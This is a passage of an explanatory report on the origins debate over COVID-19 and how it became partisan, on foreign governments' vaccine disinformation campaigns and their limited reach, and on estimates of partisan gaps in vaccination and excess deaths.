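Of the first 41 people hospitalized in Wuhan with the unexplained pneumonia, 27 had been exposed to the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market, which also sold live mammals. *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter* (Worobey, Levy and colleagues, 2022) mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. Half of them lived within 4.3 km of the market, while half of Wuhan's population lived more than 16 km away. Patients with no known link to the market lived slightly closer to it than patients with one. That makes sense if the outbreak began there, since traders and shoppers came from all over the city but would have infected people in the surrounding streets.

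Doctors may have found more cases near the market because they were looking there. To test for this bias, Worobey and colleagues removed the cases nearest the market. They could remove 98 of the 155 cases before the typical distance to the market stopped being statistically unusual, but only 38 before the cases were no longer unusually centered on it. An advisory group of scientists convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) still considers such bias possible. In its report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the group also notes that the map cannot show where the first person caught the virus, since an infected visitor might have started the market outbreak.

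Until at least November 2019, traders at the market sold raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch the virus. Officials closed the market on 1 January 2020 and swabbed its surfaces. The positive swabs clustered around stalls that sold live mammals, and some also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs. According to *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter*, the first human infection probably occurred in mid to late November, and the earliest reported market patient fell ill on 10 December. That left little time for the virus to spread widely elsewhere before it reached the market.

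The swabs are weaker evidence than they may seem. Jesse Bloom, a virologist who reanalyzed them in 2023, found that the amount of virus in a sample was most closely associated with genetic material from fish, which do not catch the virus. Infected people had probably spread the virus around the market by January, so finding it alongside raccoon dog DNA does not show that a raccoon dog was infected. No animal from the market is known to have tested positive, but Worobey and colleagues found no published tests of the live mammals most likely to have carried the virus. China also has not published thorough tests of the farms that supplied those mammals.

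### The evidence for a research accident

The Wuhan Institute of Virology is one of the main centers for research on bat coronaviruses related to SARS, the disease that spread from southern China in 2002. The closest known relatives of the pandemic virus came from bats in southern China and Laos, about 1,500 km away, so its appearance in the institute's city is a striking coincidence. But Wuhan also had four markets that sold live wild animals.

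The institute held a sample of one of those relatives, which matches 96.1% of the pandemic virus's genome. A virus from Laos matches 96.8%, but that still leaves nearly 1,000 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters. US intelligence analysts expect the direct source to match more than 99%, or fewer than 300 differences, so neither virus can have been the source.

The pandemic virus also has a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it enter human cells and that none of its closest known relatives has. In 2018 the EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with the institute, asked a US defense research agency to fund a project that included inserting such sites into bat coronaviruses. The agency declined, and nobody has shown that the researchers did the work anyway. Similar sites occur naturally in more distantly related coronaviruses. WHO's advisory group found no evidence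 that favored deliberate manipulation over natural evolution, and almost all US intelligence agencies concluded that nobody had engineered the virus.

In 2023 US intelligence officials said that some of the institute's researchers had probably not taken adequate safety precautions. They also said that several researchers had fallen ill in the autumn of 2019, with symptoms that could have been COVID-19 or an ordinary seasonal illness. But the agencies found no direct evidence that an accident had occurred or that the institute had the virus before the pandemic.

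WHO repeatedly asked China for laboratory staff's health records and for safety documents, but China refused to provide them. It has also not released 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020. The available evidence favors the market as the origin, because the early cases point to one small part of a city of 11 million people. But the lack of direct evidence for a laboratory accident is not strong evidence against one, because China has withheld the documents most likely to reveal one.

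### How the accident theory became Republican

In February 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, suggested on Fox News that the virus might have come from a Wuhan laboratory. He acknowledged that he had no evidence for this, but said China's dishonesty made it necessary to ask. *The Washington Post* called the idea a debunked conspiracy theory in a headline that it corrected more than a year later.

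Two scientific publications made the theory seem less respectable. On 19 February, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, had organized the letter, but it did not disclose his organization's work with the Wuhan institute. In March, five virologists wrote in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* that the virus was not a laboratory construct and that they did not consider any laboratory scenario plausible. Congressional investigators later released messages showing that some of the five had privately taken such scenarios seriously. The virologists say they changed their minds as they learned more, which is normal in research, but their published conclusion was more certain than the evidence allowed.

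Trump said on 30 April that he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence that the virus came from the institute. The same day, US intelligence officials said they were still examining both explanations. Trump was increasingly blaming China while facing criticism for his handling of the pandemic, so Democrats had reason to suspect that he was deflecting attention from his own record. That was a reason to doubt his stated confidence, but not to doubt the theory itself. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts had been considering laboratory scenarios since March, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*.

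Facebook began removing posts that called the virus man-made in February 2021. Its rule blurred the difference between an engineered virus and a natural one that escaped from a lab, a distinction many participants in the debate also ignored. On 14 May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that a lab accident and natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations and needed a proper investigation. One of them, Worobey, later published a mapping study that supported the market as the origin. Biden announced a 90-day intelligence review on 26 May, and Facebook dropped its rule the same day.

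Little new evidence about the virus had appeared between Cotton's remarks and the *Science* letter, but Trump had left office, and respected scientists with no obvious partisan motive were now asking where the virus came from.

Members of Congress agreed more than the public argument suggested. In March 2023 both chambers passed, without opposition, a law ordering the release of intelligence on possible links between the institute and the pandemic. In December 2024, Republicans on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory. The Democrats' own report called both a laboratory origin and a natural origin plausible.

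### What each party's supporters believed

Americans in both parties have become more likely to believe that the virus came from a laboratory. In March 2020, Pew Research Center found that 29% of adults thought the virus had been made in a laboratory, and most of them thought it had been made deliberately. In a Politico–Harvard poll in the summer of 2021, 59% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats thought it had leaked from a laboratory. In March 2023, YouGov found that 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats considered a laboratory origin definitely or probably true.

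These questions differ too much to measure the trend exactly, but the party gap seems to have been small in 2021 and wide by 2023. Even then, a small majority of Democrats accepted the lab-leak explanation, which many of their party's leaders had once dismissed. On mandates, by contrast, most members of each party opposed the other's position. Most of the detailed studies supporting a market origin appeared after 2021, so public opinion was moving away from the published science.

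### The official findings

The first international investigation was a joint study by WHO and China. In the March 2021 report, its experts rated four possible routes and called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded that this possibility needed further investigation. The visiting scientists had not inspected the institute's safety arrangements and had relied on verbal assurances from its staff.

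The US agencies have never agreed. Their assessments, listed here with the WHO findings, give a confidence level as well as a conclusion.

| Date | Who | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | WHO and China | Spread through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" | No rating |
| August 2021 | Four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural spread from an animal | Low |
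| | FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate |
| | Three other US agencies | Undecided | – |
| 2023 | Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Research-related incident | Low |
| June 2025 | WHO advisory group | Animal origin best supported, accident not ruled out | No rating |

Confidence in an intelligence assessment refers to the quality of the evidence and reasoning, not to how likely the conclusion is. Suppose two analysts both think there is a 60% chance that an accident occurred. One has read a few conflicting reports, while the other has audited the laboratory's records. The first should have low confidence, because one new document might lower her estimate to 30%. The CIA's "low confidence" therefore means that it leans towards an accident but considers the evidence thin, incomplete or contradictory.

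The Washington Times (2025) reported that Biden's national security adviser ordered the CIA's review, and that the agency reanalyzed intelligence it already had without obtaining any more. The memo recording the agency's new position is dated 17 January, three days before Trump took office. John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, who already favored the accident theory, then made the conclusion public. The timing makes it hard to dismiss the conclusion as Ratcliffe's invention, but without new evidence it is a weak reason for others to change their minds.

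The memo became public in June 2026 after the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained it through a lawsuit, as the group explains in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favoring a lab origin, while four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favored an animal origin. The three agencies drew on much of the same material, so their conclusions do not amount to three independent investigations. Hart's newsletter article *The Lab-Leak Memos*, which favors the accident theory, quotes passages from another memo saying that the Department of Energy could not collect its own intelligence on the question.

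According to that second memo, from October 2023, proof that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would strongly support a laboratory origin. Yet the analysts recorded that they had planned no specific action on the first two gaps on their list. In a cover letter for the two memos, ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, listed seven other agencies and departments that had withheld material from them.

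### Investigations and accusations in 2026

The Justice Department charged David Morens, a former adviser to Anthony Fauci, in April 2026. Fauci had led the federal infectious-disease institute during the pandemic and was a frequent target of Republican criticism. Prosecutors alleged that Morens used personal email to hide discussions about COVID-19 research from public-records requests. Some of those discussions concerned a grant to a New York nonprofit that had passed part of the money to the Wuhan institute, according to CBS News' *Ex-adviser at Fauci's NIAID indicted for allegedly attempting to hide records*. Morens later agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy, CBS News' *David Morens, former NIAID adviser, pleads guilty in COVID-19 records scheme* reports.

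The case supports Republicans' complaint that officials concealed records, but not the claim that American scientists started the pandemic. Straight Arrow News' *Fauci adviser charged with concealing COVID-19 pandemic documents* notes that the indictment did not accuse any US scientist or official of creating or spreading the virus. An official may hide emails to conceal a crime, protect a grant or avoid embarrassment, so the concealment is weak evidence about where the virus came from, though it gave people good reason to distrust what officials had told them.

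In May a CIA officer named Erdman told a Senate committee that managers had rewritten an analysis overnight to remove its conclusion. The Debrief's *CIA Denials and COVID Coverup Allegations Fuel Turbulent Week for U.S. Intelligence* reports that he also alleged they had retaliated against analysts who objected. On 19 June, her last day as director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard accused Fauci of manipulating the intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. Fauci had denied under oath that he discussed viral research with intelligence officials.

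Gabbard's office, ODNI, published her accusations under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which presents a laboratory origin as fact. Three days earlier, the office had released the memo showing that the agencies disagreed. Her statement does not mention that four agencies still favored an animal origin or that the CIA had low confidence in its own conclusion.

### China, Australia and the missing data

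In April 2020 Australia's government called for an independent international inquiry into the pandemic's origins. China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended beef imports from four large Australian meat processors and imposed tariffs of about 80% on barley. Later that year it put heavy duties on wine and restricted imports of coal, lobster and timber.

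China gave other reasons for these measures, such as unfair pricing. It had begun investigating Australian barley in 2018, and relations were already poor because Australia had excluded Huawei from its 5G network. But the Chinese embassy included the call for an inquiry in a list of 14 grievances it gave Australian journalists in November. Australia found other buyers for much of its barley and coal, but its winemakers had more difficulty. China lifted the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024. Even so, other governments had seen that asking for an investigation could hurt their trade.

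WHO's members, including China, approved a search for the virus's source in May 2020. WHO had to negotiate the terms with China, and investigators did not begin work there until early 2021. In July 2021, China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which would have included laboratory audits. Some of the genetic data from the market became available only in 2023. Chinese officials have also promoted other explanations, including that the virus came from a US Army laboratory. In April 2025, the Chinese government blamed imported frozen goods and declared its part of the search finished.

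WHO's advisory group disagreed that the search was finished and found no new evidence for the frozen-goods theory. Its members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors of the 2025 report, and one author objected to evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members defended their conclusion that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The US government also refused to give WHO the data behind its intelligence assessments.

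### Preventing another pandemic without knowing the cause

Governments do not need to know whether COVID-19 began with animal-to-human spread or a laboratory accident before guarding against both, since both kinds of event had happened before. SARS first spread to people from animals, and in 2004 researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught that virus and infected others. Settling the origin of this pandemic would add a very important case to the record, but the other danger would remain.

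Some precautions help whether a virus comes from an animal or a laboratory. Regular blood tests for people who handle wildlife or dangerous viruses could reveal an unusual infection early. Publishing virus sequences promptly would help scientists trace an outbreak to a farm or a laboratory. The case for collecting unknown viruses from bats depends more on which explanation is right. This research might identify a threat in advance if animals are the main danger, but if accidents are, it exposes people to viruses they would otherwise never have encountered.

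Well before COVID-19, Americans were arguing about rules for gain-of-function research, which alters a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous or transmissible. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. Those disputes were mainly between scientists who feared accidents and scientists who feared losing useful research. After 2020, the debate over the rules also became a debate about Fauci, the Wuhan grant and China. Virologists who opposed tighter rules could appear to be protecting themselves, and politicians could seem to be assigning blame by supporting them.

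The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect a year later. In May 2025, Trump instead ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and an end to such funding in China and other countries with inadequate oversight. He gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they missed the deadline. Both administrations favored tighter oversight, but researchers were left without settled rules.

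The dispute also hindered international agreement. WHO's members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025 that committed them to stronger prevention, but the United States was leaving the organization and did not take part. Kennedy told the other governments that WHO had helped China promote a false story about an animal origin. The Trump administration also objected to the treaty for other reasons, including national sovereignty, so settling the question of the virus's origin might not have brought the United States back. China risked appearing to admit guilt if it opened its laboratories to inspectors, even though routine inspections would be useful whatever had happened in Wuhan.

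## Foreign governments' disinformation

During the pandemic, Russia, China and the United States all tried to turn people in other countries against a rival's vaccines or to blame a rival for the virus. They used official accounts, state media and fake identities. False claims are misinformation, and they are also disinformation if the people spreading them mean to deceive. Most of the covert campaigns whose audiences investigators could measure reached few people. On Facebook in the United States, misleading stories that fact-checkers never flagged, including some from ordinary newspapers, discouraged vaccination far more than the falsehoods they flagged.

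### Russia's promotion of Sputnik V

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before testing it in large trials, and looked for buyers abroad. *Short Assessment of Narratives and Disinformation Around the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes almost daily efforts by Russian officials, state companies and state media to promote the vaccine and discredit its competitors. The European Medicines Agency, which reviews drugs for the EU, was a frequent target. Pro-Kremlin outlets accused it of stalling Sputnik V for political reasons.

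Some of the material was true but slanted. Russian and Chinese outlets sensationalized reports of deaths after Pfizer injections in Norway, though most of the patients who died were old and frail. In March 2021 Russian state media focused on rare blood clots among people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Regulators later listed the clots as a very rare side effect.

Pro-Kremlin outlets also varied their message by audience. They accused Ukraine's government of "genocide" for refusing to buy Sputnik V. In Belarus they mocked Western vaccines until the Russian and Belarusian governments made vaccination a priority, then toned down their anti-vaccine messages.

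Attribution, or establishing who or what caused a harmful event, was easy here because many of the outlets and accounts were openly Russian. According to Associated Press (2021), the Sputnik V account replied that all its statements were correct, and the Kremlin had already denied running such campaigns. EEAS represents one of Russia's targets, so it is not neutral. Its examples range from invented claims to slanted coverage of real events.

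### Fazze's offers to influencers

Fazze, a marketing agency that operated mainly from Russia, secretly spread attacks on COVID-19 vaccines. Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes two bursts of activity. In late 2020, fake accounts aimed mainly at India and Latin America claimed that the AstraZeneca vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. The vaccine does use a modified chimpanzee virus, which gave the claim a trace of fact. In May 2021, the agency circulated a document, supposedly stolen from AstraZeneca, with a table that purported to show a much higher "casualty rate" for Pfizer's vaccine. Each burst came while several governments were deciding whether to authorize the vaccine it targeted.

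Fazze put several steps between a claim and its source. It posted articles and petitions on sites such as Medium, Reddit and Change.org, then linked to them from fake accounts. It also offered money, reportedly 2,000 euros, to influencers with large followings on YouTube, Instagram or TikTok if they repeated the claims without revealing the source.

Those offers exposed the operation. According to The Guardian's *Don’t blame Russian trolls for America’s anti-vaxx problem. Our misinformation is homegrown*, the German YouTuber Mirko Drotschmann made his offer public on 18 May, and the Frenchman Léo Grasset did the same within a week. Journalists and independent researchers traced the agency's ownership, and Facebook connected the fake accounts to the agency but could not establish who had hired it. The Russian government is an obvious suspect, since a firm working from Russia was attacking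 two of Sputnik V's competitors, but no published evidence proves the government's involvement.

### China's claim about Fort Detrick

China's best-known claim was that the virus came from the United States. In March 2020, Chinese officials suggested that an American soldier had brought it to Wuhan during a military sports competition, or that it had come from Fort Detrick, a US Army research site in Maryland. They had no evidence for either claim.

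Chinese officials raised Fort Detrick again when pressure over Wuhan's laboratory grew. On 27 May 2021, the day after Biden announced his intelligence review, a foreign ministry spokesman answered a question about it by asking what secrets Fort Detrick held, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that tracks foreign interference. In August, a Chinese ambassador wrote to WHO's director-general to demand an investigation of the site, according to *Doubtful Points about Fort Detrick (USAMRIID)* (2021) by the state broadcaster CGTN.

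China Daily's *Doubtful Points about Fort Detrick (USAMRIID)* also argued for an investigation, on the grounds that American doctors might have mistaken early COVID-19 cases for influenza and that a laboratory at the site had shut down in 2019. The laboratory did suspend some research that year over safety failings, but nothing connects it with the virus, and the earliest known cases were in Wuhan. The demand was useful to China even if few foreigners believed the claim, because WHO wanted to audit laboratories in Wuhan and China could now reply that American laboratories should be audited too.

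Fake accounts supported China's official position. On 24 July 2021, an account in the name of Wilson Edwards, a supposed Swiss biologist, claimed that the United States was pressing WHO to blame China. CyberScoop's *Meta scrubbed a fake scientist’s account that spread bogus COVID-19 claims* reports that Chinese officials were promoting the claim within an hour. State media also ran stories about it until the Swiss embassy in Beijing announced that Edwards did not exist.

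*Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) linked the network behind Edwards to people in China, including employees of the cybersecurity firm Sichuan Silence and people associated with state infrastructure companies. Verdict reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, found no connection between the firm and the Chinese government, although the firm said on its website that it worked for the police ministry.

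In 2023 American prosecutors made a more direct accusation, charging 34 Chinese police officers over a scheme that allegedly used thousands of fake accounts to harass critics and spread government messages, including some about COVID-19. No court had tested the allegations, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* says that the officers were at large and believed to be in China.

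### The American campaign in the Philippines

The US military ran a secret campaign to discredit Chinese vaccines. Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), which republishes a Reuters investigation, dates the campaign from the spring of 2020, under Trump, to mid-2021, under Biden. Military staff and contractors in Tampa, Florida, ran accounts that posed as Filipinos and warned against Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Their slogan, in Tagalog, was "China is the virus". Other accounts told Muslims in Central Asia that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, which made the main vaccine available in the Philippines, said its product contained no pork.

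The American military ran the campaign because its commanders feared losing influence over the Philippines, an ally, to China. China had promised the country early access to its vaccines, and President Rodrigo Duterte had said he would stop challenging Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one officer told Reuters. At least six senior State Department officials objected, but a secret 2019 order allowed the military to go ahead without their approval.

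Facebook warned the military in the summer of 2020 that its staff had easily identified the accounts. Biden's National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in the spring of 2021, though some continued into April. Reuters found accounts that matched descriptions from former military officials, and the social network X traced others to Tampa using technical records.

In June 2024 the Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness, according to a document described in The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). But a spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted, and would not say whether contractors were.

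By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. That low figure is poor evidence that the campaign worked, because Sinovac's vaccine had arrived only in March and supplies were limited. Many Filipinos had also lost confidence in vaccines years earlier, after a new dengue vaccine turned out to increase the risk of severe illness in some children. A study led by Heidi Larson found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018.

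The campaign could still have caused deaths. Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year, so people who distrusted it often had no alternative, whereas many Europeans who distrusted AstraZeneca's could take Pfizer's.

### Why existing divisions make disinformation cheap

Foreign campaigns can save money by using distrust that already exists. The American accounts exploited Filipinos' fears about vaccines and their suspicion of China. Fazze's fake accounts commented on a Facebook page called "Texans for Vaccine Choice", where they could expect to find skeptics. When a country's own politicians and television hosts cast doubt on a vaccine, foreign operators can repeat their claims. The operators do not have to invent a persuasive claim or build trust, because the politicians' and hosts' supporters have already heard the claim from people they believe.

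Such work needs little money. Facebook found that the accounts it removed in the Fazze case had spent only about $200 on advertising, none of it for the vaccine campaign. Domestic groups also run many deceptive campaigns. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) reports that most of the 52 networks the company removed in 2021 targeted people in their own countries.

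The same divisions limit how much a foreign campaign can add. A voter who has often heard a claim from her own party's commentators learns little when an anonymous account repeats it. A foreign government could still plausibly benefit without persuading anyone if news of its interference leads people to dismiss their fellow citizens' sincere objections as enemy propaganda, though this harm is hard to measure.

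### How many people the campaigns reached

Investigators have published some figures on the size of the campaigns, but they rarely know how many people saw the messages and so could have been persuaded by them.

| Campaign | Size | What is known about its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian promotion of Sputnik V | Official accounts and state media in many languages | EEAS gives no estimate of viewers |
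| Fazze | 65 Facebook and 243 Instagram accounts | About 24,000 Instagram followers, and about 1,000 likes in the first burst |
| Network behind "Wilson Edwards" | 595 Facebook and 86 Instagram accounts | Chinese officials and state media spread the claim further |
| US military accounts in the Philippines | At least 300 accounts on X | Tens of thousands of followers across the military's fake accounts, but views unknown |

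Meta's *November 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) calls the Chinese network "sprawling and unsuccessful". Platforms have an interest in describing the operations they remove as failures, but the figures support a similar judgement of Fazze, whose two main petitions drew fewer than 1,500 signatures in total. The influencers it paid attracted somewhat more attention. State media can reach far more people than fake accounts, so the covert campaigns' small audiences do not show that the open campaigns were equally weak.

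Research on the 2016 presidential election shows more clearly who sees posts from foreign accounts. Eady and colleagues (2023) compared Americans' survey answers with the Russian posts that appeared in their Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. Users saw far more posts from ordinary news media and politicians, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting.

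### Whether they changed behavior

False claims about vaccines can persuade people who see them. Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed American and British adults either false or accurate posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Among those who had said they would definitely get vaccinated, the false posts reduced willingness by about 6 percentage points relative to the accurate ones. But the researchers ensured that people saw the posts and recorded their answers immediately, so the experiment does not show how much such posts reduced vaccination in ordinary life.

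Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, used experiments with 18,725 people, ratings by members of the public and machine learning to estimate the persuasive effect of 13,206 links about vaccines. They then combined those estimates with the number of times American Facebook users had viewed each link.

How many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a false post reaches 10,000 people and makes 2% of them unwilling to be vaccinated, while an alarming but accurate story reaches 2 million and makes 0.5% of them unwilling. The false post is four times as persuasive, but it dissuades 200 people and the accurate story dissuades 10,000.

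The Facebook data showed a similar pattern. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but unflagged posts that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times as much impact overall, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his injection, reached more than 50 million Facebook users. The story had over six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. The death was real, but the headline encouraged readers to blame the vaccine before investigators had established a cause.

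This research compares flagged with unflagged content, so it does not measure how much foreign governments contributed. Foreign operators can also share accurate but misleading stories that fact-checkers will not flag, as Russian state media did with stories about vaccine side effects. But they probably add little to the reach of a story that has already reached 50 million people through a major American newspaper. In the United States, the known covert campaigns had small audiences, so they are unlikely to have caused much of the party gap in vaccination.

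Comparisons between countries seem to suggest a larger effect. *Social media and vaccine hesitancy* (Wilson and Wiysonge, 2020) compared vaccination data for 166 countries with experts' ratings of how often foreign governments spread false information on each country's social media. Each additional point on the experts' five-point scale was associated with a fall in average vaccination coverage of about 2 percentage points a year.

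That association is weak evidence about COVID-19. The data came from before the pandemic, and the ratings covered political disinformation in general, not just claims about vaccines. Foreign governments may also target unstable countries, where vaccination falls for other reasons. Ukraine, for instance, was a major target of Russian disinformation in the mid-2010s and ran short of vaccines. The estimate is also implausibly large for a lasting causal effect. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would lower coverage by 8 percentage points a year, enough to take a country from 90% to 50% in five years.

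Better evidence of harm comes from an operation that was not meant to influence opinion about vaccines. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination program as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news in a campaign against vaccination. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) found that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with more support for Islamist parties, relative to those with less. The story was true, and local opponents of vaccination spread it to people who were inclined to believe them. Vaccine opponents in the Philippines can now use the true story of the Pentagon's campaign in the same way.

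## What the partisan gap cost in lives

Partisan differences in vaccination probably caused tens of thousands of American deaths, and possibly more than 100,000. The best evidence comes from a study of voters in two states, where Republicans began dying at higher rates than Democrats only after every adult could get a vaccine. Studies of counties cover the whole country but cannot identify the party of the people who died. Nobody has measured the national toll directly, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

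### How clustering can keep an outbreak going

How far a virus spreads depends partly on whom unvaccinated people meet. Epidemiologists use the term assortative mixing, or homophily, for people's tendency to mostly meet others like themselves.

Suppose a country consists of two equal groups. In one, 90% of people are vaccinated, and in the other, 60% are. These rates are close to the shares of Democrats and Republicans who had received a dose by October 2021. Suppose also that the vaccine prevents 80% of infections. That leaves 28% of the first group susceptible (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28) and 52% of the second (1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52). If nobody were immune, each case would infect 2.2 other people, a number epidemiologists call R0.

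People in both groups keep a share h of their contacts for their own group and spread the rest evenly over everyone. At h = 0.7, they have 85% of their contacts within their own group, made up of the reserved 70% and half of the other 30%. The number of people in group i whom one case in group j infects is then:

K_ij = R0 × s_i × (h × δ_ij + (1 − h)/2)

Here s_i is the susceptible share of the group catching the virus, and δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same group and 0 otherwise. The formula gives four numbers that form a next-generation matrix. At h = 0.7, a case in the less vaccinated group infects an average of 0.97 people in that group and 0.09 in the other. A case in the more vaccinated group infects an average of 0.52 people in that group and 0.17 in the other.

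After a few rounds of infection, each round is larger or smaller than the last by a constant factor. That factor, R, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and the outbreak grows only if R is above 1.

| h | Contacts within own group | R | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.88 | The outbreak dies out |
| 0.5 | 75% | about 0.95 | It dies out more slowly |
| 0.7 | 85% | about 1.005 | It just keeps growing |
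| 1 | 100% | 1.14 | It grows in the less vaccinated group |

Average coverage is 75% in every row, but whether an outbreak grows or shrinks depends on how much the two groups mix. With complete separation, 100 cases in the less vaccinated group would grow to about 380 per round after ten rounds, while with even mixing, 100 cases would fall to about 28. If both groups had 75% coverage, R would be 0.88 however people mixed. At h = 0.7, about one in six infections would still occur in the better vaccinated group.

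Published models support the general point. *Homophily impacts the success of vaccine roll-outs* (2021) shows that R equals R0 × (1 − efficacy × coverage) when vaccinated and unvaccinated people mix evenly, but not when vaccinated people cluster together. It also uses data on contacts between age groups to estimate mixing from January to September 2021. In the countries and regions studied, vaccinated and unvaccinated people almost always had less contact with each other than even mixing would produce. This estimate reflects only differences in age, because the model assumes that people of the same age mix without regard to vaccination. *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily* (2021) uses a next-generation matrix and finds that stronger clustering raises the coverage needed to stop an outbreak.

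The inputs in the two-group example are illustrative. Democrats and Republicans share many workplaces, schools and families, so the true value of h is uncertain. The example also ignores immunity from earlier infections, and its R0 is low for the Delta variant. If R0 were 5, R would be 2.0 with even mixing and 2.6 with complete separation, so the outbreak would grow either way. Clustering can therefore determine whether an outbreak happens only when R is close to 1. Otherwise, it affects how fast the virus spreads and who catches it.

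### Deaths among voters in Florida and Ohio

Death certificates do not record a person's party. For *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) therefore matched death records with the 2017 voter files of Florida and Ohio, the only states whose older files were readily available. Their sample contained 538,159 deaths between January 2018 and December 2021 among people aged 25 or over. The pandemic could not have influenced the party records because they predated it.

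The researchers used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to predict how many people of each party and age group would normally die each week in each county. Excess mortality was the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded the prediction. They then compared excess mortality between Republicans and Democrats of similar age in the same state and week. Each party had its own prediction, so a long-standing difference in health between the parties would not by itself create a gap.

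| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Adjusted gap in points | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 – March 2021, before all adults were eligible | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 | −2.5 to 0.3 |
| April – December 2021, after all adults were eligible | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 | 6.0 to 9.3 |

The 7.7-point gap means that Republicans' excess death rate was 43% higher than Democrats' (7.7 divided by 18.1). That percentage compares only deaths above the expected number. Counting all deaths, about 126 Republicans and 118 Democrats died for every 100 deaths expected in each party, a difference of roughly 7%.

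Vaccination is the obvious explanation. The gap opened in the summer of 2021 and widened that autumn. It was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and close to zero in those with the highest. But Wallace and colleagues had no data on individuals' vaccination status or cause of death. Party might also stand in for something else that affects the risk of dying, such as chronic illness, income or health insurance. That factor could explain the result only if it became much more dangerous to Republicans around mid-2021, which the researchers note the arrival of Delta could have caused.

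Some of the results fit the vaccination explanation less well. Nearly all of the gap came from Ohio, and over the pandemic as a whole, Republicans in Florida did not have significantly higher excess mortality than Democrats there. The study classed Floridians by party registration but Ohioans by the party primary they had recently voted in. Primary voters may be more committed partisans, which could explain part of the difference between the states.

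The gap also varied by age. Republicans had significantly higher excess mortality among people aged 75 and over, but the difference was not significant between 25 and 64, and Democrats had the higher rate between 65 and 74. Lower vaccination among Republicans does not by itself explain the higher Democratic rate in that group.

The size of the gap also depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, *Excess death rates for Republicans and Democrats during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2022), compared pandemic deaths with those of 2019 alone. It put the gap at 1.6 points before all adults were eligible for vaccination and 10.4 points afterward, or 153% of the Democratic rate. The later version's figure was 43%, mostly because its method produced a much higher excess death rate for Democrats, about 18% instead of 7%. The gap in points changed far less,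 and in both versions it was statistically significant only after all adults were eligible.

### How the death toll moved to Republican counties

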